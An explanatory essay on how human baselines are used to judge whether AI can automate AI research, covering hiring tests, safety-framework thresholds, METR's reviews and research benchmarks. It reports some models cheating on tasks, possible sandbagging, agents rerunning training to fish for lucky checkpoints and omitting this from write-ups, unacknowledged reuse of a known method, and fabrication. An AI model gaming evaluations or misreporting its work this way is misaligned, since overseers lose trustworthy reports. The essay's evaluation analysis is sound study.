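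A good score on a hiring test still shows that a model can speed up an unfamiliar program, which is useful in itself. In *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks*, Wang, Attard and G. (2026) describe a sprint in August in which Anthropic's engineers worked with Claude on the company's own website and desktop app. The time before a user could type on a freshly loaded page, measured at the slow end of normal use, fell from 3.1 seconds to 0.55. They summarise the experience as "Once Claude can measure something, it can make it faster." The engineers steered the work and kept looking for more things to measure. A large part of real performance engineering therefore resembles the hiring test, and Claude seems to be as good at that part as its test scores suggest.

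Anthropic's performance engineers now spend more of their time on the other parts of their job. Hume lists difficult debugging, designing systems, working out how to verify that they are correct, and making Claude's code simpler and more elegant. OpenAI said in September 2026 that as automation progresses, the tasks hardest to automate take up a larger share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. When a model beats engineers at a task, the engineers soon stop doing much of it, so we learn less and less about their job by comparing them with the model on that task.

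### What Anthropic replaced the test with

Once the best strategy on the test was to let Claude do everything, the test no longer separated good candidates from poor ones. Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume didn't want to, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because engineers use AI at work and should be able to distinguish themselves while using it. Others suggested requiring candidates to do substantially better than Claude alone. But Claude works so fast that candidates who try to direct it are always catching up with what it has just done, and they might do better to let it work without them.

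Hume eventually solved the problem by making the test unusual. The new puzzles are inspired by the programming games of the studio Zachtronics, in which players build programs from a tiny and awkward set of instructions. Candidates try to use as few instructions as possible. Hume left out the usual debugging tools, so candidates also have to decide whether to build their own, and they may ask an AI model to do it. Opus 4.5 failed the first medium-hard puzzle, and colleagues who knew the problem less well than Hume confirmed that they could beat the model.

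Early results looked promising. Candidates with better past work tended to score higher, and one of Hume's most capable colleagues scored higher than any candidate had at that point. This is weak evidence that a company's best staff would set a higher baseline than its applicants.

But the puzzles no longer look like the job. Hume regrets this and writes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have." He argues that the old test worked because it resembled real work, and the new one works because it simulates novel work. The new test is also a poor way to compare people with models. Hume chose this kind of puzzle because Opus 4.5 failed at it, so people's lead over that model results from his choice of test. Citing these puzzles as proof that engineers are still ahead would repeat the launch announcement's mistake in the other direction.

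Other hiring tests at Anthropic have had the same problem. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) reports that Felix Rieseberg, an engineering manager at Anthropic, removed the coding interview from his team's hiring process in October. Watching candidates solve small problems had weakly predicted how they would do on his teams, but it no longer did after Claude became good at such problems. Rieseberg has no replacement yet and looks through portfolios for small prototypes that show taste and principled thinking. These are sensible things to look for in an engineer, but nobody has a program that scores them, so they will be of little help in setting a human baseline.

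### The best of how many engineers?

Simple statistics show how fast the best score rises as a company tests more engineers. Suppose engineers' scores on a task follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. About two-thirds of engineers then score between 50 and 70. A company tests n of them, picked at random. For the best of them to score no more than x, every one of them has to score no more than x, so:

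P(best ≤ x) = Φ(z)ⁿ

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which x exceeds the average, and Φ(z) is the share of all engineers who score below x. The expected best score in a group of any size follows from this formula. With 8 engineers, it is about 1.4 standard deviations above the average, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2.

| Engineers tested | Expected best score | Chance that an agent scoring 80 beats them all |
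|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 98% |
| 8 | 74 | 83% |
| 30 | 80 | 50% |
| 100 | 85 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 92 | Almost none |

The agent is equally good in every row. A company that tested eight engineers would probably report that its agent had beaten the best of them, but it probably couldn't say that if it had tested a hundred. A company can therefore get a flattering but accurate headline by testing fewer people.

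Real scores may not follow a bell curve. One candidate in Hume's first batch finished far ahead of everyone else, which suggests that a few engineers are much better than the curve would predict. If so, the best of 1,000 is even further ahead of the best of 8.

Luck also matters when groups are small. If two companies with equally good staff each tested eight people, their best scores could differ noticeably. In this example, the best score in a group of eight typically varies by about 6 points from one group to the next, while the average varies by only about 3.5.

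The record holder has usually been lucky as well as good. Suppose scores on two equivalent versions of the test have a correlation of 0.7, and the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 92 on the first. We should expect that person to score about 83 on the second. An agent that scores 88 would be below the record but would probably beat the record holder on a second test. To know whether an agent is better than a particular engineer, we have to test the engineer more than once.

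Company staff are not a random sample either. If a company hired the top 3% of applicants on this test alone, the new staff would have averaged about 83 when they applied. On a second sitting they would average about 76, slightly higher than the expected best score of eight random applicants. A report that an agent beat "eight engineers" is hard to interpret unless it explains how the company chose them.

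A percentile avoids most of these difficulties. In September 2026, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with the 80th percentile of experts on its biology tests. The 80th-percentile score was 54% among 19 scientists with doctorates on one test and 36.4% among 12 on another. On a bell curve, the 80th percentile is about 0.84 standard deviations above the average, however many people a company tests. An estimate from 12 experts is still rough because it depends mainly on the score of about the third-best person, but testing more people makes the estimate more accurate without systematically raising it. AI companies could report their engineers' results on AI research tasks the same way.

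### Effort and home advantage

Many of Hume's candidates kept going past the four-hour limit because they were enjoying themselves. Staff who take the same test in the middle of a busy week have much less reason to try hard. In the earlier example, suppose three of the eight engineers lose interest and score 20 points less than they could have. The average falls from 60 to 52.5, but the expected best score falls only from 74 to about 72, because those three would often not have come first anyway. This is the only way in which the best score is a more robust baseline than the average.

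Familiarity with the code probably affects engineers' scores more than effort does. Hume's test gives staff no special advantage, since nobody has worked with its fictional chip before. Engineers are far faster on their own code than equally skilled strangers, as METR found when it timed its maintainers against contractors. A company could therefore make its engineers look good by choosing tasks from its own code, or make its model look good by choosing a self-contained puzzle.

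OpenAI has tried both kinds of task on its models. Along with GPT-5, it introduced a test built from 20 real problems from its own research and engineering. Each had delayed a major project by at least a day and taken a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve. The model gets the code and the experiment records and has to explain what went wrong. GPT-5 scored 2%, the highest of any model at the time.

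The engineers' implied score is 100% only because OpenAI chose problems that its teams had eventually solved. They also worked in groups, for as long as it took, on systems they had built themselves. The test favours the engineers about as much as the two-hour puzzle favoured Claude. In April 2025, OpenAI's models had nearly perfect scores on its hiring questions for engineers, but in August its best model could diagnose almost none of the problems that those engineers had solved at work.

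## How do companies use these comparisons to judge danger?

GPT-5's 2% on those problems is more useful to a company's safety team than the earlier models' near-perfect interview scores. A model that can't work out why an experiment failed is not ready to run a research programme by itself, but passing an interview doesn't show that a model is ready. Companies therefore use AI research tasks mainly to rule out a capability. They argue that a model that falls short of human engineers cannot yet automate their research, so the safeguards meant for automated research are not yet required.

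### When a failure is reassuring

The argument has four premises:

1. A model that could automate AI research would reach the human baseline on these tasks.
2. The testers got the model's best performance, or something close to it.
3. The model still fell short of the baseline.
4. A model that cannot automate AI research does not need the stronger safeguards.

An inflated baseline makes the first premise false. If a company sets the baseline at the best result among 1,000 job applicants, a model could do everything the company's ordinary researchers do and still score below it. A baseline that is too low does less harm, because it only makes the company worry too early.

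A capable model can also look harmless if testers fail to draw out its full abilities. Anthropic (2026) admits, in the notes it publishes alongside its safety framework, that some of its tests in the framework's first year didn't use basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts or having it reason step by step, though it considered the risk of a serious underestimate low. A model might also hold back on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using an AI system to check GPT-5's reasoning for signs of this. METR concluded that GPT-5 was probably not holding back strategically, though the review found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading.

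An example with invented numbers shows how much elicitation matters. Suppose that, before the test, a model has a 10% chance of being able to automate AI research. A model with this ability would pass a well-run test 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass half the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 1%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 17%, because the tasks are much easier than the job. With poor elicitation, the pass rates might fall to 60% and 30%, and a failure would then lower the chance only to about 6%.

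METR disputes the fourth premise. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes hypothetical AI systems that do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results, while people only choose the direction of research. These systems would not fully automate AI research, but they could still speed it up enormously. If this is right, a company can show that its model can't replace its researchers and still be wrong to conclude that it needs no stronger safeguards.

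### Where three companies draw the line

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives two ways to reach its threshold for AI research. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at up to five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably because of automation. To meet this second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress", compared with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI.

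Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that, in a normal year, more computing power and better algorithms together multiply a company's effective computing power by 9. In a year at double the rate, they would multiply it by 81. Anthropic stresses that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

OpenAI set its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and Google DeepMind set its own in its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. In paraphrase, the three companies' thresholds are:

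| Company | Compared with people | Compared with past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI, "High" | The same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | None |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
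| Google DeepMind | Models could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | AI use has made progress substantially faster than in the past |

Comparing an agent's score with an engineer's is most relevant to the thresholds about replacing people. It is less relevant to OpenAI's "High" threshold, which is about uplift, or how much AI helps researchers. An assistant can make a researcher much faster without being able to do the researcher's job, and an agent that outscores engineers on isolated tasks may be a poor assistant.

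Anthropic used to set a much lower human standard. In March 2025 it split its AI research threshold into two levels, and a model reached the first if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence, and that doing so required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy, and the current version no longer includes the entry-level threshold.

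It looks bad when a company removes a limit just as its models approach it, but the new policy kept a threshold for acceleration, which turned out to be the one that mattered by the end of the year. Anthropic revised the threshold's wording twice, in April and in July. Under the July version, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools sped up research while other causes slowed it by the same amount, because overall progress would be steady. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

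Anthropic has also changed what it promises to do after a model crosses the line. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans for automated research include ambitious security projects, complete logs of its critical AI development work, and systematic tests of how its models behave. It promises to delay development until it has a strong safety case only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic reasons that if one careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That is a serious argument, but it means that Anthropic no longer promises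 to pause whenever a model passes a human baseline without adequate safeguards in place.

### Cut-offs in hours of expert work

Until 2026, Anthropic mainly used its own tasks to test for automated research. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists six tasks in the first of two internal suites: speeding up kernels, forecasting time series, training a model by reinforcement learning on text, training a language model, training a four-legged robot by reinforcement learning, and completing a compiler task. The card also lists a survey of staff who had used the model.

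The result of such a task is usually a speedup or an error rate, which the designers must relate to human ability. Anthropic did this by matching particular scores to hours of expert work. On the kernels task, a 300-fold speedup corresponded to about 40 hours of expert work, according to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical essay on the Opus 4.6 system card. The task's cut-off was a 100-fold speedup, and Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold.

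In another task, which Anthropic repeats at every release, the model optimises a piece of code. Winsome Marketing, a marketing blog that relays Anthropic's figures, reports that a skilled researcher gets about a fourfold speedup in four to eight hours. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 got a threefold speedup, so Anthropic could still say that its best model did worse than a person given a day. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview got a 52-fold speedup.

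The 52-fold result can't be converted back into hours of expert work, because the human figure isn't enough to tell how long a person would take to get that far. It might take months, or only a second day if the person found one very good idea. Hours of expert work are useful for setting a threshold, but of little use for measuring a model that has far exceeded it.

These comparisons also have the weakness METR found when it compared contractors with maintainers, which is that people new to a codebase take much longer. If Anthropic's 40 hours are those of an expert who is new to the code, somebody who works on it every day might need only two to eight. Even 40 hours is only one working week, far less than a real research project takes. A model that failed to match a week's work was clearly not about to replace a research department, but matching a week of well-defined work, though impressive,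 is still a long way from the threshold.

This arrangement worked well while models failed, but it stopped being useful once they began to pass. In the earlier example, a pass raised the chance of a dangerous ability from 10% to 17% because half the harmless models failed. If 95% of harmless models pass as well, a pass leaves the chance at 10%. Even the hardest cut-offs did not last long. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Mythos Preview completed two of the three tasks that Anthropic estimated at more than 40 hours of human work.

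### Sixteen researchers

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. It surveyed them on whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an L4, Anthropic's grade for an entry-level researcher, within three months and with modest improvements to the model's scaffolding and tools. The most reassuring answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)."

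Eleven people chose it and five did not. Anthropic then asked the five what they had meant. It concluded that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its February risk report said that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

METR reviewed that part of the risk report, saw the survey questions, and learned that one of the five had never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different." METR thought it more accurate to say that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer, and it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

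The answer options matter more than the missing answer. If all 16 people had believed there was a 40% chance, they would all have ticked the lowest box, and Anthropic's unanimous result would not have ruled out a 40% risk. METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

The follow-up was also lopsided. Anthropic asked the five people who had given worrying answers to reconsider, but METR doesn't mention a similar request to the eleven who had given reassuring ones. Any changes would therefore probably be towards "unlikely". METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure.

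METR also complained that the survey opened by telling staff it was one of the main inputs to the safety decision, and that its key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Both may have nudged people towards low estimates. METR's own experiments on programmers had made it doubt that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work, let alone how good a new model would be with better tools.

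Another objection is that the company surveyed its own staff, so the people who decided whether Opus 4.6 needed stronger safeguards worked for the company that wanted to release it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with the decision to release the model under the existing safeguards but summed up the use of a staff survey as "Yikes." He added that every other company's system was worse.

Asking the staff made some sense, because the threshold concerned an entry-level job at Anthropic and few outsiders know what such a person does all week. But nobody measured that person's work. Each respondent compared the model with a remembered or imagined junior colleague, which is about the least reliable human baseline used in AI testing. Anthropic could have collected a better one by recording what several new researchers achieved in their first three months and giving Opus 4.6 the same assignments.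 That would be slow, and a company that releases a model every couple of months may not want to wait.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated an important field of research. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report (METR, 2026). A company can't count on having that kind of outside evidence before a launch, because most of it comes from public use afterward.

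The next survey was less reassuring. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked 18 researchers about Mythos Preview, and one thought it could already stand in for an entry-level researcher. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave examples of the model's shortcomings relative to human researchers, including fabrication and ignored corrections. Such examples are good evidence that a model is not yet a trustworthy colleague, but they can't show how often the model or human researchers make these mistakes.

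### Measuring the speed of progress

METR had recommended looking at the research itself, for instance at how quickly algorithms become more efficient and how much the company spends on different inputs. Chan and colleagues had made similar proposals, such as tracking the share of research spending that goes to equipment and computing rather than people. These measures are appealing because they don't require guessing what an entry-level researcher would do. If AI is speeding up research, progress should get faster.

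In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) adds that Anthropic saw signs of acceleration and had a stronger internal model, "Model 2", which it did not plan to release. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said the pace of progress had not yet doubled but that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

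Anthropic invited METR to investigate. METR worked from 12 August to 29 October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR interviewed around 15 key Anthropic staff and saw internal data on training, computing power, spending on AI agents and the test scores of unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the extracts in thezvi.

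METR had to establish the cause of the acceleration separately, because this calculation does not identify it. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Its best guess was that about 80% came from the use of AI in research, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this number very uncertain. People were still in charge, and staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them rather than making important contributions on its own.

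Staff gave far higher estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. The human baseline in these polls is each person's guess at how productive they would be without tools they now use all day.

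Even if a factor of 12 is accurate, overall progress could only double. Suppose researchers do half their work 12 times as fast, while the other half consists of waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten. The whole project then takes 54% of the time it used to, a speedup of 1.85. The work that AI can't speed up limits the gain, so a company can't infer how fast its research is progressing from how fast its researchers work.

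### How solid is the doubling?

Toby Ord objected that Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and that such runs tend to bring a one-off jump. Adjusted for that jump, the index shows progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Luisa Rodriguez, who discussed METR's findings on an 80,000 Hours podcast, called this a fair point about the test scores. But she also relayed a reply from AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted.

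That reply is accurate but rather unsatisfying. METR wrote about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

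If progress was unusually slow during the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, a return to normal would look like acceleration. The speedup also looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with competitors' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR thought Anthropic might have been catching up, or that its models might be less closely tuned to the tests. All the tasks in the index are easy to grade, so progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

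Unreleased models account for part of the difference between METR's figure and earlier ones. Anthropic had reported a speedup of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR got 1.9 after adding newer internal models. METR also compared the public August risk report with a private version and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic had publicly put the speedup at less than a factor of 2, which gave readers little indication of how close to 2 it was. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers.

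The evidence that the acceleration is real is stronger than the evidence for any particular figure. Ord's 1.4 and METR's 2 both lie within METR's range, but only METR's 2 would reach Anthropic's threshold, and outsiders can't choose between them without the redacted pages.

### The threshold of November 2026

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold requires Anthropic only to "observe or expect" a doubling. Rodriguez notes that the company said it was evaluating the implications but did not say what it would do next. McCandlish had already promised a report on the speed of progress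 and new safety and security measures.

An expected doubling is harder for outsiders to check than an observed one, since the forecast depends on models that only Anthropic has seen. But reading the threshold to include expected doublings is more cautious. A company that waited for proof that progress had doubled over a long period would get its safeguards ready late, and by then its models might be speeding up research even more.

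Human baselines in the usual sense played almost no part in this decision, since nobody gave Anthropic's engineers and its newest model the same task and compared their scores. The policy's human standard would have supported the opposite decision, because in September Anthropic had still judged Mythos 5.1 far from able to replace its scientists and engineers.

The comparison still has a human baseline, though less visibly. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained progress the company achieved without much help from AI. That baseline reflects what its researchers and their computers could do together, rather than what one engineer could do with eight hours and a script. METR's reference period is a less pure baseline of this kind, because Anthropic's staff were already using Claude to write code well before October 2025. If Claude had already sped up their work,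 the true acceleration over unaided research is larger than METR's figure.

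## Do good scores against engineers predict real research ability?

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and warned that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR handled suspect runs (METR, 2026). With those runs excluded, the horizon was 71 hours, or almost nine working days, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to the magazine R&D World. METR did not consider this estimate robust. In another test, published in October, the same model had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training language models. It achieved 15% of the improvement reported in a human-written paper.

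A gap like this has two plausible explanations. Tidy, automatically scored tasks may leave out abilities that research needs, such as judging which results are worth having, in which case scores could keep rising with little effect on research. Or real work may be harder, so that agents reach the same level on it later, in which case a high score is a sign of what agents will soon do at work.

### Experienced developers on their own code

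In 2025, METR found signs of a gap between agents' benchmark scores and their usefulness in real work. Agents were doing well on coding benchmarks, so METR ran a randomised trial of how much AI tools helped good programmers with their ordinary work. Sixteen developers, who had contributed to their open-source projects for five years on average, listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%.

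The trial ran from February to June 2025, so its tools are long out of date. Unlike most baseliners, its participants also knew their code extremely well, as did the METR maintainers who fixed problems 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors. An assistant that would greatly help a contractor may slow down someone who already knows which line to change.

METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. In February, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero difference, but METR thinks the true saving could be much larger.

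METR no longer trusted the method because some developers kept tasks out of the experiment when they expected AI to help a lot with them. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would then save 20% of the total time. If the developer withholds three of those four, the measured saving on the remaining seven tasks is only 7%.

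Timing had also become unreliable because, as METR noted, many developers now run agents on several tasks at once. If a developer works on three tasks during the same two hours, separate timers record a total of six hours.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase." Anyone who wants a baseline from engineers working without AI will have the same difficulty, because the engineers who still agree to take part may be those who benefit least from AI.

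Another problem is that code can pass a benchmark's tests and still be unacceptable to the people who run the project. In March 2026, METR published a study in which maintainers of open-source projects reviewed agents' solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that counts a bug fix as correct if it passes the project's tests. The maintainers would not have accepted about half of the solutions that passed.

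Maintainers also reject some human code, so METR corrected for this by asking the maintainers to review human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. Suppose they approve 70% of the human changes and 35% of the agents' changes. The agents' raw rejection rate would be 65%, but their approval rate relative to the human code would be 35 ÷ 70, or 50%. METR's finding of about half already includes this correction. But the agents couldn't revise their code after a maintainer commented on it, as human contributors normally can, so some of the rejected code might have been ready to merge after another round.

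### Published papers as the human standard

For research tasks, a published paper can supply the human result. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five papers that leading AI conferences had selected for special presentation. They kept each paper's data, scoring code and baseline methods but removed its new method. An AI agent has to form its own hypotheses, run experiments and try to beat strong human results on the paper's measures. The five papers provide 39 smaller tasks.

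AIRS-Bench, also from February 2026, has 20 tasks from machine learning papers. When it came out, agents beat the best published human result on 4 tasks and fell short on the other 16.

Four out of 20 may understate the agents' ability, because the human standard is a record, often the result of months of work by a team. A competent researcher who attempted all 20 tasks under the agents' conditions might not have set a single record. But the comparison could also overstate the agents' ability, because their training data may include these public papers.

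*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports first results from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI that uses a paper the models had not seen. That paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each started from a strong existing method and had to invent something better, with 3,000 processor-hours and no internet access. Owen and Bye score each result as a share of the improvement that human researchers achieved with SDPO, so the existing method scores 0 and SDPO scores 1.

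GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading and 15% on a strict one. Its method made training significantly slower, which the generous figure doesn't take into account. For the strict figure, Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the improvement that was within the scope of the task. The strict figure is more useful to a company, which has to pay for the extra training time. Even 15% may overstate Sol's ability to invent methods, since the improvement seems to have come from earlier methods that it could look up.

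Fable 5 claimed an improvement but achieved none. Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance, and their transcripts show that they recognised this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A research team that used these agents would have to check every result, which would take up much of the time it hoped to save.

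Owen and Bye also tested models that probably knew the answer. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data likely included the paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 still fell short of the published result when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. A lack of ideas therefore can't be the whole explanation, because these agents could have known what to build and still didn't match the published result.

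InnovationEval used a single paper, which was presumably published because its idea worked, so the 15% doesn't mean that Sol is 15% as good as a researcher. If ten good researchers had the same starting method and 3,000 processor-hours, several of them might well achieve nothing. Epoch AI could test this by recruiting some researchers, which would provide a human baseline in the usual sense.

### Unpublished papers, graded by their authors

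A lot of research has no single number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had researchers who wrote those papers grade the agents' work. They call this a shadow evaluation. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One is about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other is about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is being given a different kind of data than before.

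The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, extra money for experiments and full access to the web. They had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The reviewers scored the results 2 ("Reject") and 1 ("Strong Reject") on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents were good at the engineering, better than experts had predicted. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators what they expected, and nine of the eleven who answered this question thought the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents ran hundreds of experiments almost entirely without technical help, and one repaired four rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. The reviewers also liked the literature reviews and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas.

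The agents went wrong when those first ideas failed. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, on weak evidence. It used the remaining 110 or so hours for a paper arguing that no detector of the desired kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this a huge leap from a few failed attempts.

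More feedback would probably not have helped. A separate AI reviewer read the drafts over about fifteen rounds of revision, never recommended acceptance, and identified many of the faults the human reviewers found later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Their papers exceeded the conference's page limit, so the organisers would have rejected them without a review.

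Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, to check whether the set-up had caused the faults. Most of them returned, though Sol misjudged its budget in the opposite direction. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before properly testing its best idea. Sol reported its negative finding honestly, although it had not been honest about its repeated runs in InnovationEval. One possible reason is that its task in InnovationEval was to get a higher score, while its task in the shadow evaluation was to write a convincing paper.

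The two reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. They were also co-authors of the study, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. These biases would be serious if the papers were borderline. NeurIPS has twice had separate committees judge the same submissions, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But scores of 2 and 1 are far from borderline, and both reviewers gave specific reasons.

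The experiment has a larger weakness as a comparison with people, because no people were given six days to answer the same questions. The human authors had worked for months and used far more processor time. The reviewers graded only the agents' papers, so there is no human score on the same scale. Kirgis and colleagues argue that more time wouldn't have helped because the agents left so much of their budget unused. That seems right about the agents, but a capable doctoral student might also have written a bad paper in six days. Testing a few students under the agents' conditions would show how much of the failure comes from the deadline.

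According to Kirgis and colleagues, Fable 5 was not in this experiment because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits also applied in InnovationEval, they may explain part of Fable 5's failure there.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has a different kind of evidence, records of the tasks its researchers give agents every day. In November, OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The tasks came from the company's own research, so nobody had to clean them up for a benchmark.

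OpenAI's September report sorted tasks by the estimated time a human would need and used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI described no timed attempts by people. Naam reports that the November figures use an updated method, but OpenAI still calls the hours estimates.

The September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which is sensible because a classifier can't tell whether they succeeded. But those tasks, such as deciding whether a result is interesting, probably need the most judgement, so even OpenAI's real-work figures may favour tasks that are easy to check.

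Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's breakdown with figures from the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). The broad categories of communication, analysis and research infrastructure may overlap with the narrower tasks.

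| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The lowest rate is surprising because code for running and serving models has to be fast, and agents do best at speeding up code, both on benchmarks and on Anthropic's hiring test. But the hiring test is one self-contained program with an exact score, while a company's serving code has to work with many other systems. Researchers may also give agents harder problems in this area. OpenAI warns that the choice of tasks also affects the trend, because researchers may delegate different work as the models improve.

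In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction explains how this is consistent with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day. Over the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that needs a correction every few hours can be useful as an intern, but it can't run a project on its own over a weekend.

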